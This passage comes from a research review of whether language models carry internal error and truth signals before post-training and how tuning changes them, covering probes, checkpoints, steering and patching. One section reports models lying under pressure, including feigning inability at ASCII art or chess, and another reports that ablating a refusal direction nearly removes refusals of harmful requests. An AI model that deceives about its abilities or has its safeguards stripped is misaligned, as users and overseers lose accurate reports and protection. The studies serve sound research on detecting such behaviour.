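With a larger model, Qwen3-32B, added to the possible sources of activations, the advantage for the three smaller models was 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC, averaged over layers. Together, the two sets of figures imply that the models' own probes scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions. The advantage reached 0.081 at the best layer. It was near zero in the early layers and became reliable at around the tenth to fifteenth layer, so a probe placed too early would miss it.

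When Ashuach and colleagues reduced the questions to their names and nouns, the probes kept a substantial part of their accuracy on factual questions. Much of the signal therefore came from what the question was about.

Isolating the part of the signal that is specific to one model takes a lot of data. The set of 1,000 school mathematics problems produced between 142 and 216 disagreements for each pair of models. With 150 questions, half of them errors, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.05, which is larger than the advantage measured on factual questions. The sets of 10,000 questions produced enough disagreements to reduce the standard error to between 0.01 and 0.02.

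## Measurements of base models and training checkpoints

A probe that passes these controls shows that one model contains an error signal. To learn when the signal appeared, researchers apply the same readout to checkpoints from the middle of pretraining, the base model, and the version after each stage of post-training. Much of the evidence comes from the openly documented Olmo models.

Early work compared models of different sizes. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were in the right format. They also had models answer open questions and then give the probability that each answer was true, with encouraging results. They then trained models to predict from the question alone whether they knew the answer. This ability carried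 over only partly to new kinds of question, where the predictions were poorly calibrated. The work made it plausible that much of the signal comes from pretraining, but comparing sizes can't show when in training the signal appears.

### Truth probes from early pretraining to the finished model

In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. They used facts from a public database to write pairs of statements that differ only in the answer, such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" (true) and "Bruce Darnell served in United States Marine Corps" (false). They measured probe error as 1 − AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 0 is perfect.

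Whether a statement is true doesn't depend on which model reads it, so the labels are the same for every model. This avoids the problem that tuned and untuned models make different errors. However, the probe learns to recognise false statements in general rather than the model's own mistakes.

The main experiments used 20 base models from five families. Across the seven Qwen2.5 models, the error of a probe that read every layer fell from 0.18 on the model with half a billion parameters to 0.056 on the one with 72 billion. Each doubling of model size lowered the error by about 14%. None of these models had been through post-training, so pretraining alone gives a strong truth signal.

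The number of labels matters as much as the model. For a model with N billion parameters and a probe trained on D labels, Wu and Wei fitted

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N),

where E(N) is the lowest error that the model allows. For the seven-billion-parameter model, E(N) is about 0.10. The formula gives an error of 0.32 with 1,000 labels and 0.14 with 10,000. If a team used 1,000 labels for its "before" probe and 10,000 for its "after" probe, it could report an AUROC gain of 0.18 without changing any weights.

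The best layer for a linear probe was always between 64% and 80% of the way through the network, and probing the last layer instead raised the error by 0.018 to 0.085. This makes it more likely that Kapoor and colleagues' last-layer probe understated the signal in their frozen models. A more powerful probe, with a hidden layer of 256 units, did no better on average than a linear one across 13 base models.

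Wu and Wei then applied the linear probe to intermediate versions of Olmo 3. These are the probe errors with a million labels:

| Stage | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Early pretraining (10,000 and 15,000 steps) | 0.286 | 0.177 |
| End of the first pretraining stage | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| End of the second stage | 0.105 | – |
| Released base model | 0.111 | 0.072 |
| After post-training | 0.096 | 0.062 |

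The smaller model beat guessing by 0.389 before post-training and by 0.404 in its final version. The 0.015 gain came during supervised fine-tuning, since the later post-trained versions scored within 0.002 of the first one.

Post-training helped much more when the probe had few labels. With 1,000 labels, it cut the smaller model's error from 0.21 to between 0.14 and 0.16, and the larger model's from 0.15 to between 0.10 and 0.11. These gains are three to five times as large as those with a million labels. The information was mostly in the base model already, and post-training made it easier for a probe to find. Under the description length measure that Voita and Titov proposed, this would appear as a shorter code.

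The pattern was similar in Qwen2.5, which has a post-trained version at each of its seven sizes. With 100,000 labels, the post-trained version's probe error was 0.60 to 0.87 times the base model's. Based on the fitted curves, the post-trained models needed about one-eighteenth as many labels to get halfway from guessing to the lowest error. One exception to the improvement was the post-trained Qwen3.5 with 27 billion parameters, whose error of 0.036 was slightly worse than the 0.032 that the fitted law predicts for a base model of that size.

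#### Knowledge as a rival explanation

A model can hardly recognise a false statement about Bruce Darnell's military service if it has never learned where he served. Probe error could therefore fall during pretraining just because the model learns more facts.

Suppose a model knows a share k of the facts. The probe gives false statements about known facts a high error score, true statements about known facts a low one, and all other statements the same middle score. It then ranks a random false statement above a random true one unless the model knows neither fact, in which case the scores tie. Counting a tie as half an error, the probe error is (1 − k)²/2. If k rises from 24% to 53%, the error falls from 0.29 to 0.11, which matches the whole improvement in the smaller Olmo model between the first measurement and the released base model. Greater knowledge could therefore explain the improvement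 without any change in how the network represents truth.

The same explanation works less well for post-training. Extra knowledge lowers the error that the probe approaches as labels increase, so its benefit should be largest with many labels. Wu and Wei, however, found the largest benefit with few labels.

Part of the post-training gain could come from the layout of the prompt. Base and post-trained models both received each statement as a user's message in a conversation. Using the same template for both is good practice, but post-trained models have seen far more text in that layout.

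### One truth direction, two refusal directions

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether training stages share a signal by applying a probe trained on one model to another. They used the base, supervised fine-tuned and final instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Training a new probe at each stage wouldn't answer this question, because each probe may rely on different features.

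For each model, they averaged the activations over true statements, did the same for false ones, and took the difference. This gives a direction in the space of activations, and a statement's position along it serves as a truth score. They found the direction from five sets of simple statements, on subjects such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols, and tested it on a sixth. Averaged over the six possible test sets, the accuracies for Llama are:

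| | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe from the same model | 89.5% | 90.6% | 92.7% |
| Probe from the base model | 89.5% | 91.3% | 93.2% |

The base model's probe did slightly better on the tuned models than their own probes, so post-training kept the direction almost intact. The bottom row also shows a small gain with the probe held fixed, which means the activations became easier to classify. Two thirds of that gain came from the statements about cities, where accuracy rose from 81% to 96%.

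Du and colleagues also added the direction to a model's activations, or subtracted it, to flip the model's verdict on a statement between "TRUE" and "FALSE". In the tuned models, the base model's direction worked about as well as their own, with effects differing by at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible effect.

Unlike the truth direction, the refusal direction differed between the base model and the instruction-tuned Llama. The instruction-tuned model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction from its activations cut this to 1%, while removing the base model's direction cut it only to 95%. Adding its own direction made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's made it refuse 8%. The method can therefore detect a direction that post-training changed, which makes the match on truth more convincing. The difference was smaller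 after supervised fine-tuning alone, when adding the base model's direction still made the model refuse 85% of harmless requests.

They also looked into why post-trained models are more confident than base models. Some neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons, sharpen or flatten the answer probabilities without changing which answer is most probable. Base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons with similar weights, so these neurons do not explain the difference. Post-training can evidently preserve a truth signal while changing the confidence that users see.

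These experiments used short statements, written by people, that were clearly true or false. A model's own wrong answers are a harder test, since the model usually treats them as plausible.

### Probes for the model's own mistakes

Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answer would be right, using 16 datasets that ranged from trivia to school mathematics and programming. In base models, the probes usually beat the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, and most accuracies were between 60% and 80%.

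They then looked at two kinds of training. One was ordinary instruction tuning. The other adds a new token to the vocabulary that stands for "I don't know", and changes the training loss so that the model learns to use it. Cohen and colleagues conclude that both significantly improve the uncertainty signal. Their scores for each dataset, taken from the best layer each time, are more mixed:

| Model and training | Average before | Average after | Datasets where the score rose |
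|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction tuning | 0.687 | 0.725 | 11 of 16 |
| Qwen3-14B, instruction tuning | 0.723 | 0.720 | 7 of 16 |
| Mistral-7B, "I don't know" token | 0.689 | 0.673 | 7 of 16 |

Two sets of mathematics problems supplied about 60% of Llama's gain. In the other two rows, the average fell slightly.

The better evidence that tuning changed the signal is its location and how widely it applies. In the tuned models, accuracy peaked several layers earlier, and a probe trained on one dataset worked better on others. In the base models, a probe trained on one dataset often did little better than guessing on another, because the directions for different datasets were nearly unrelated, apart from some sharing among similar tasks such as mathematics. Tuning may have combined several narrow signals so that one probe can work across many topics. This could be a substantial improvement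 for a user who needs one confidence score that works everywhere, though tuning added little for probes fitted to each dataset separately.

Cohen and colleagues also found that model size hardly mattered. The averages for Llama base models with one, three and eight billion parameters are 0.674, 0.680 and 0.687. Wu and Wei found much lower probe error in larger models, but they used the same labels for every model, while Cohen and colleagues based the labels on each model's own mistakes. Larger models may represent truth better but score about the same, because a larger share of their remaining errors is the consistent kind that Tan and colleagues found hard to detect.

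#### Tool calls: a finding in the other direction

Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, found a case in which specialised tuning was associated with a weaker signal. They gave 18 models 750 tasks each and trained linear probes to spot faulty tool calls. A tool call is a structured request that a model writes to run software, and it can be faulty because of a wrong value, a missing argument or a value of the wrong type.

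Among models with about eight billion parameters, probes scored an average of 0.05 AUROC higher on five that had general instruction tuning than on four that developers had tuned specifically for tool use. Yeats and colleagues then compared two models built from the same Llama-3.1-8B base. Probes scored 90–95% on the general model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 72–83% on Hermes-3, which was tuned for tools. When set to catch 90% of the faulty calls, the probes also flagged 15–35% of the correct calls in the general model and 50–60% in Hermes-3.

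The two models differed in how often they made errors and in what kind. The general model got 47% of its calls wrong, and about four fifths of those errors were values of the wrong type. Hermes-3 got 16% wrong, and fewer than a third of those were type errors. If a probe detected type errors with an AUROC of 0.97 and all other errors with 0.78 in both models, the weighted averages would be 0.93 for the general model and 0.84 for Hermes-3. Much of the gap could therefore appear even if both signals were equally good. Yeats and colleagues had excluded the general model from their main analysis because of its high error rate.

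The five-against-four comparison is less prone to this problem because all nine models got 84–89% of their calls right. But those models come from different developers and base models, and Yeats and colleagues call the pattern correlational. They did not measure the shared Llama base, so they can't tell whether tool tuning weakened the signal or general tuning strengthened it. Scoring both models' probes on one fixed set of calls, separately for each type of error, would be more informative than another pair of overall AUROCs.

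### Self-correction during pretraining

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) measured models' behaviour rather than what a researcher can extract with probes. It tested whether 40 partly trained checkpoints from the 7, 13 and 32 billion parameter versions of Olmo 2 could recover from flawed reasoning.

In one setting, the researchers took worked solutions to problems in mathematics, code, logic and trivia, and had a stronger model introduce small mistakes that led to a wrong answer. They then added the word "Wait," and let the checkpoint continue. In the other setting, the flawed solution was the checkpoint's own. Each setting covered six datasets and 40 checkpoints, for 240 combinations. Models repaired at least one planted error in 231 combinations, and at least one of their own errors in 154.

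The researchers correlated two measures with the logarithm of the computing power spent on pretraining. One was the share of final answers that were correct, and the other was the share of outputs that openly acknowledged a mistake. These are the averages over the six datasets:

| | Correct final answer | Acknowledged mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| The model's own errors | 0.36 | 0.72 |

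With more pretraining, models acknowledged their own errors more often, but their success at correcting them rose much less reliably. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by using only questions that every checkpoint of a given model size had got wrong, which also kept the questions the same at every stage. This left 41 to 140 questions in each of the mathematics and trivia sets.

Every solution in both settings contained an error, so acknowledging a mistake is weaker evidence of error detection than it looks. A model that answered every "Wait," with "I got it wrong" would acknowledge every error, but it would say the same after correct solutions, so its AUROC for telling the two apart would be 0.5. A fair test would also include correct solutions with the same prompt, to count false alarms.

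A further experiment on mathematics problems shows how the prompt worked. The researchers compared "Wait," with no prompt at all and with "Wait, I made a mistake". When a model responded to "Wait," by acknowledging an error, it did about as well as when the prompt had told it there was one. When it did not, it did about as well as with no prompt. Let e be the share of outputs that acknowledge an error. Accuracy with "Wait," was then close to

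e × (accuracy when told of the mistake) + (1 − e) × (accuracy of unprompted silent corrections).

Longer pretraining raised e, but it also made the models better at mathematics. A model can reach the right answer by solving the problem again, without locating the flaw. Essential AI counts this as implicit reflection, but for attributing an error signal, it belongs under general ability.

### A null result that came from the test

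*Can A Base LLM Verify Its Own Math?* asks base models for an explicit verdict. Some proposals for self-improving models have the model judge its own solutions and learn from the ones it accepts. This can work only if a base model recognises correct reasoning better than it produces it.

The researchers registered their test in advance, with four conditions and a fixed rule for what to do next. They used the base version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters and 51 hard problems that it had failed from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. *When The Verifier Is The Only Trustworthy Feedback Source*, which describes the same experiment, adds that none of 1,024 attempts per problem had succeeded. The model failed every part of the test, so the researchers followed the rule and cancelled a planned run on a model with seven billion parameters.

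They then made 17 further measurements outside the plan, on models with up to 72 billion parameters. They compared the probability that a model gave to a fixed final answer after reading a correct solution with the probability it gave after reading a corrupted one. The difference was close to zero in every measurement, for base models, instruction-tuned models and models trained to reason at length. The researchers took this as a general limit on what language models can verify.

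A reviewer found that the corruption changed the reasoning but left the final answer in place. In an invented example, a solution for 17 × 24 adds 340 and 68 to get 408. The corrupted version might give 17 × 4 as 58 and still end with 408. A model that copies the number from the end of the solution gives 408 the same high probability both times, so the test could not have detected whether the model had followed the steps.

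Four new tests covered eleven model configurations from the Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, Llama-3.1, Mistral and Gemma-2 families. One changed the final answer along with the reasoning, another asked for a YES or NO verdict on the solution, a third varied the prompt format, and the last measured how improbable each token was under the model. Two of the four, including the token test, gave a positive signal on every model and every problem. The token test detected where the corruption had occurred.

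The verdicts were less consistent. Verdicts from every Qwen and DeepSeek-R1-Distill model separated correct solutions from corrupted ones, but those from the three other base models, in the Llama-3.1, Mistral and Gemma-2 families, barely did. Among models with seven billion parameters, instruction tuning made the separation more than five times as large.

The researchers then gave the Llama base model a small LoRA add-on, trained on 1,000 examples with YES or NO as the target. Five minutes of training raised the separation from zero to 2.67. Since the model had already shown the internal signal, this is good evidence for access, meaning that tuning taught it to express a distinction it could already make. A researcher who had compared only the verdicts before and after tuning would have concluded that the 1,000 examples taught the model to check competition mathematics.

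It is less certain how far this extends to a model's own errors, because the tests used planted ones. A corrupted step contains a token that the model would probably not have written, so its probability is low. The model's own mistakes consist largely of tokens that it rated as likely, so token probabilities may miss them, much as sampling misses errors that a model repeats. The Olmo 2 checkpoints were also better at repairing planted errors than their own, though question difficulty explains part of that gap. The original registered test still failed, and the corrected tests don't show that a base model can teach itself to solve problems on which all its attempts fail.

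### Better solvers and their own answers

Training a model to solve problems does not automatically teach it to check its answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) tracked a model as it trained on mathematics and found that its answers improved without a matching improvement in its ability to verify them.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared 37 models as solvers and as checkers, including base and post-trained versions. A checker reads a problem and a proposed answer, reasons about them, and declares the answer correct or incorrect. Their main measure is

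verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct.

If a model solves 60% of problems and 75% of the answers that the checker accepts are correct, the gain is 15 percentage points. Post-training for reasoning reduced the gain when models checked their own answers but increased it when they checked answers from other model families.

Lu and colleagues suggest that the first result arises because reasoning models already check their work as they solve a problem, which leaves less for a second check to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models, 73% from DeepSeek-R1 models, and 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Stronger solvers were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers, perhaps because they favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning.

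After reasoning training, the models became worse at checking their own answers but better at checking others' work. Much of the decline in self-checking may therefore come from the errors that remain rather than from damage to the error signal. Scoring all versions on one fixed set of answers would help separate the two causes.

### What the order of events shows about cause

Where these studies measured a base model, they found some usable signal before post-training, including for Wu and Wei's false statements, Cohen and colleagues' wrong answers, and the corrupted AIME solutions. The size of any later gain depends mostly on how the signal is read out. A probe trained on many labels gained little from post-training, a probe trained on few labels gained more, and a model's stated verdicts sometimes went from not separating correct from incorrect at all to separating them clearly. Tool calls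 are the main exception, but the evidence there is too confounded to overturn the pattern.

If a probe on the base model already has an AUROC of 0.89, later fine-tuning did not create that signal. But a rise between two checkpoints is much weaker evidence that the stage between them caused it, because a stage changes many things at once. The second pretraining stage of Olmo 3 used about 2% as many tokens as the first, yet it cut the smaller model's probe error by 30%. That stage was heavy in mathematics and code, which are unlikely to contain facts about who served in which army. The new mix of text may have reorganised what the model already knew, or the optimiser settings may have mattered more than the text. Separating these explanations requires starting two runs from the same checkpoint and changing only one ingredient.

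The order of the training stages also makes it hard to attribute gains to one stage. Wu and Wei found that supervised fine-tuning produced nearly all of the post-training gain and that DPO added little. But in Olmo 3, DPO always came after supervised fine-tuning, when the easy gains had already been made. DPO might have achieved as much if it had been applied directly to the base model. Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison of Mistral models, in which the DPO version was the worst calibrated, has the same limitation.

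Correlations across checkpoints also look like stronger evidence than they are. The 40 checkpoints of Olmo 2 come from three training runs, one for each size, so they provide far fewer than 40 independent observations. Almost everything improves during pretraining, including factual knowledge, arithmetic and the ability to follow a format. Any two of these will correlate, both with each other and with training compute, even if neither affects the other.

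Even a signal that survives post-training may play no part in the tuned model's new behaviour. Du and colleagues copied activations between models while the models judged simple facts. Activations from the base model nearly always worked in the tuned model, but activations from the tuned model often failed in the base model, so post-training had added new representations alongside the old ones. A tuned model that reports uncertainty could be using either, and comparing scores at successive checkpoints cannot show which.

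## Whether the trained behaviour uses the older signal

Suppose a frozen probe on the starting checkpoint has an AUROC of 0.80, and fine-tuning raises the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.55 to 0.78. Training may have taught the model to use the information the probe found when it states its confidence. Or the model may have learned from the training labels that it does badly on history questions, and still not use the older signal. The grid of four scores described earlier could be the same in both cases.

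*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found little overlap between two directions in models' activations, one that tracks whether the answer is accurate and one that tracks the confidence the model states. Their cosine similarity was below 0.04, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.016, so the overlap was close to chance. Later layers could still convert one direction into the other, so this doesn't prove that the signals are unconnected. But reading the internal accuracy estimate and pushing the stated confidence to match it was enough to improve calibration by a factor of four to seven.

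Two kinds of test can show whether training connected the behaviour to the older signal. In a transfer test, researchers train the model on one task and test it on another that should draw on the same signal. In an intervention, they change the model's activations and check whether its behaviour changes.

### Practice in one format, tested in another

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, used both kinds of test on Llama-3.1-8B. Its hypothesis is that models already have some internal structure for judging their own uncertainty, and that later training routes this structure into reports and decisions. That leads to four predictions:

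- Before any training on the task, the model's self-evaluation should already track the uncertainty in its answers.
- Training on a decision should improve reports, or the reverse.
- After training, a linear probe should recover answer uncertainty more easily from the activations at the point where the model reports its confidence.
- Changing the activations along the relevant directions should change the reports.

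The researchers used two tasks. In one, the model stated its confidence, which they compared with the spread of its probabilities over the answer options when it answered the question itself. The other was a Delegate Game like the one Ackerman used. All four predictions held. The pretrained model's stated confidence aligned with its answer uncertainty better than chance, and the alignment improved with instruction tuning and again with LoRA fine-tuning.

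The most informative result is that fine-tuning on the Delegate Game improved stated confidence. The training labels were only "answer" or "delegate", so the model never practised writing a confidence number, and learning a new response format can't easily explain the improvement. The interventions changed the confidence reports while mostly preserving answer accuracy, so their effect did not come from general damage to the model.

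The result is still weaker evidence about error detection than it looks. The researchers compared stated confidence with the model's answer uncertainty, and a model could report that uncertainty perfectly and still miss errors it makes consistently. Transfer can also happen without an older signal. If the Delegate Game teaches a model to delegate chemistry questions, the model may also state low confidence in chemistry. A test that changed both the format and the topic would rule out this explanation.

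#### Single questions and pairs

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, found much less transfer. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on two tasks. In one, the model answered a question and stated its confidence as a number. In the other, it saw two questions and chose the one it was more likely to answer correctly.

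The researchers based the training targets for both tasks on consistency, meaning how often a model gave the same answer when sampled several times on a question. For single questions, the target confidence was the share of answers with that consistency that were right. For pairs, the target was the question with the higher consistency.

The table shows results for GPT-4.1-mini, averaged over three question sets on subjects outside the training data (common misconceptions, medicine and law). The single-question score is the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones. The pair score is the chance that the model picks the question on which its samples agreed more.

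| Training | Single questions | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Single questions only | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Pairs only | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Each kind of training improved its own task but not the other. Training on both gave the best scores on both, except that the larger Llama model scored slightly lower on pairs after joint training (0.66) than after training on pairs alone (0.69). Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned the two tasks as separate routines rather than as two expressions of one uncertainty signal.

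That conclusion is right about the trained routines but doesn't rule out an older signal. Both sets of targets came from the model's own samples, so the information was available before training, at least to anyone who sampled. Training may have taught the model to use that information separately for each kind of response. A side experiment supports this reading. Training on raw consistency, without using an answer key to convert it to accuracy, gave an equally good AUROC but a calibration error 0.27 higher. The answer key therefore taught the model what numbers to write, and the better ranking came from learning to report its own consistency. The model may still have learned which kinds of question it answers inconsistently, instead of reading its uncertainty on each one.

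The two studies may disagree because of their tasks. Delegating and stating a confidence both require a judgement about one question, while the paired task requires two judgements and a comparison. Delegation may therefore be closer to stated confidence than a paired choice. The studies also used different models, and one measured transfer against answer uncertainty while the other measured it against correctness. Training separate copies of one model on each of the three tasks, then scoring each copy on the other two, would settle most of this.

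#### Lies of an unfamiliar type

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), published on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, reports a stricter transfer test. Lies differ from ordinary errors because the model gives a different answer when asked neutrally. But the test suits the attribution problem well, since a model that can tell when it is contradicting its own beliefs should be able to do so for any type of lie.

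The researchers collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings. They asked a model a question neutrally and again under pressure (for example, while it played a company's spokesperson), then looked for contradictions between the answers. They then used LoRA to train Gemma 3 models to answer "did you lie?" with a single token. The training set had about 5,000 examples covering half the lie types, and they tested the models on the other half.

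AUROC on the trained types rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other types it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting the model without training. Transfer depended on surface similarity. A detector trained on models denying that they could make ASCII art also worked when models pretended to be bad at chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. This fits Yax and colleagues' finding that what trained confidence tracks depends on how close the questions are to the training data.

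Most of the gain came in the first 50 training steps, or 400 examples. Fast learning usually counts as evidence that training used an older signal, but the evidence is weak here because what the model learned did not transfer, and a few hundred examples can be enough to learn a surface cue.

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations for the failure. The model may have no access to the causes of its own answers, some of the labelled lies may be reflexes rather than deliberate deception, and role-play may change what the model believes. Their labels were also noisy, and a check by GPT-5 changed about a quarter of them, so the failure is partly due to a poorly defined target. But larger models did well without training. Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 when simply asked, so fine-tuning could add almost nothing for that model.

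### Steering and patching

At each layer, a language model holds a vector of several thousand numbers for every token it has read. Interventions change these vectors while the model runs.

In **steering**, researchers first find a direction associated with a behaviour, usually the difference v between the average activations with and without it. They then add some multiple α of that direction to an activation h, or remove whatever part of h lies along it:

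adding: h′ = h + αv

removing: h′ = h − (h · v̂)v̂

Here v̂ is v scaled to length 1. If h is (3, 4) and v̂ is (1, 0), adding twice v̂ gives (5, 4), and removing the direction, which researchers often call ablation, gives (0, 4).

In **patching**, a researcher runs the model on two inputs that lead to different behaviour, then repeats one run with the activation at a chosen token and layer copied from the other. If the behaviour changes to match the other run, the copied activation contained information that the rest of the network uses.

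If adding a direction to the model's activations produces a behaviour, the direction is sufficient to cause it, although the model might normally produce the behaviour in another way. If removing the direction stops the behaviour, the model needs that direction. If removal has no effect, the model may have a second copy of the information. Any large change to the activations can disrupt a model, so the experiment also needs a random direction of the same size as a control, and a check that the model still writes sensible text.

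### Directions from base models

An intervention can link a signal to training if it takes a direction from the base model and tests its effect on the tuned model's behaviour. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, did this for backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the same model fine-tuned for reasoning.

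The tuned model wrote solutions to 300 problems, and GPT-4o marked where it backtracked. The researchers then ran the same text through both models and computed a direction from each model's activations about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually at the start of the preceding sentence. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74.

Adding the base model's direction to the tuned model made it write "wait" and "hmm" far more often, about as often as adding the tuned model's own direction did. Adding either direction to the base model had no such effect. The base model therefore already had the representation, and fine-tuning gave that representation a new effect on behaviour. The direction had only a small projection onto the output for words like "wait", so it did not work by directly making them more likely.

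This is good evidence for a mixture of access and construction. The base model already had the representation but no working link from it to backtracking, so training built that link. The evidence about errors is much weaker. The researchers counted words and didn't test whether the model backtracked more often after a mistake than after a correct step. The direction was also a poor probe for backtracking, because it was active through much of the text. Random noise increased the use of "wait" too, although by less. All of this evidence comes from one pair of models.

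*From Emergence to Control* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studied similar behaviour in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and a version of it distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On mathematics problems, the pretrained model reconsidered its reasoning in about 0.6% of answers, and the distilled model in almost 100%. When the researchers gave the pretrained model the start of a distilled model's solution, up to the point where the distilled model had written "wait", it reconsidered its reasoning in 18.6% of cases.

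This may not show the hidden capacity for reflection that Zhu and colleagues infer. A base model continues text in the style of what it has just read, and this text came from a model that often writes "wait". To show that the base model recognised the right moment, one would also need to know how often it wrote "wait" when the text was cut off at points where the tuned model had carried on without it.

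Their steering experiments provide stronger evidence. Amplifying a reflection direction they computed raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the mathematics problems from about 45% to 57%. Forcing the model to continue by adding the word "wait" raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. In the tuned seven-billion-parameter model, suppressing the direction shortened the average solution from 3,585 tokens to 2,439 and lowered accuracy by 1.5 points.

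This does not necessarily contradict Ward and colleagues, who could not make a base model backtrack. The steering results for pretrained models are about accuracy and length, and a model can write longer and better solutions without backtracking. The two studies also used different models and applied the direction differently. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites Venhoff and colleagues, who found that reasoning models mainly learn when to use behaviours that base models already have.

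#### Recognising unfamiliar names

*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), an older study, is more closely related to uncertainty. It used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many separate features, to study the base version of Gemma 2. It found some features that respond to names the model can recall facts about and others that respond to names it can't.

The researchers then intervened on the chat version, which Google had trained to decline questions it could not answer. Adding the "unknown" feature made the two-billion-parameter model refuse almost every question. Removing that feature's direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. A direction found in the base model could therefore trigger a behaviour that post-training had taught and was important to it, as one would expect if training used an older signal.

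The feature detects unfamiliar names, though, not errors. A model can recognise a famous footballer's name and still get his birthplace wrong. Testing error detection would require the same experiment with a direction that separates right from wrong answers about familiar names.

Whether training uses an older signal may also depend on what it teaches the model to produce. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained Llama-3-8B to state calibrated confidence and found that the main change was a sharper mapping from late activations to confidence words. Training a model to write a special marker whenever it is uncertain seemed to change the earlier computation more. Training for stated confidence therefore looks more like giving the model access to an older signal, and training for the marker more like constructing a new one, though both interpretations rest mainly on how the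 activations changed.

### Changing answers and changing verdicts

An accurate probe may detect a signal that the model never uses. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens with mistakes in step-by-step reasoning. A linear probe on Qwen2.5-3B predicted whether a solution was wrong with an AUROC of 0.95 on 200 mathematics problems. The model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.67, averaging 4.55 out of 5 on wrong solutions and 4.87 on right ones. On the four other models with separate test problems, the probe scored 0.72 to 0.85.

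The researchers then tried to use the signal to improve the model's answers in four ways:

- **Steering.** They subtracted the error direction while the model reasoned. Accuracy rose from 53% to 56% at best in the smaller model and fell to 47% at the strongest setting. In a model with seven billion parameters it rose from 60% to 64%.
- **Selection.** The smaller model wrote 12 solutions, and the researchers kept the one that the probe rated least likely to be wrong. This gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for taking the most common answer. A perfect selector would have reached 88%.
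- **Retrying.** Asking the smaller model to revise every solution lowered accuracy from 60% to 57%. Asking only when the solution really was wrong raised it to 61%.
- **Patching.** They copied activations from a correct solution into a new attempt at the same problem. Replacing the activations cut the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to 35%, and an equal blend of old and new cut it to 0%.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic and not causal, like a thermometer that measures a fever but can't cure it.

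This may be partly because the probe mostly measured how hard the problem was. Twelve solutions to one problem all share its difficulty, so a probe that detects hard problems can't choose between them. The probe did give wrong solutions higher error scores than right solutions to the same problem. In the 3B model the gap was 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly normal, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65, far below 0.95.

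The patching test is also weaker evidence than it seems, because two solutions to the same problem use different words in different places, and an activation from one may not fit in the other. Nonsense output shows that the edit broke the model, which could happen whether or not the signal was causal. Subtracting the error direction in this last experiment raised the larger model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, which points the other way. But all the accuracies reported for that model are multiples of one fifteenth, so the gain was probably two problems out of 15, which is too few to support either view.

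More importantly, all four tests measured whether the model solved more problems, but a model could use an error signal to report doubt without getting better at mathematics. Even a useful signal can have a limited effect on answers. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), researchers asked the model to recompute steps that a probe had flagged as faulty. The model corrected up to 11.8% of 178 real errors and kept all 22 correct steps that the probe had flagged by mistake.

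#### A signal stored after the answer

Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, instead measured the model's verdict on its answer. They start from the distinction in neuroscience between first-order and second-order accounts of confidence. In a first-order account, one signal both chooses the answer and sets the confidence in it, so a model that always gives its most probable answer has no basis for deciding that the answer is wrong. In a second-order account, a partly separate process evaluates the answer after the model has produced it and can mark it as wrong.

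Gemma 3 27B answered trivia questions, then judged each of its own answers right or wrong. It accepted 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. As a second-order account predicts, the model's stated confidence predicted which wrong answers it would reject (AUROC 0.74), while the token probabilities from the original attempt did not (0.48).

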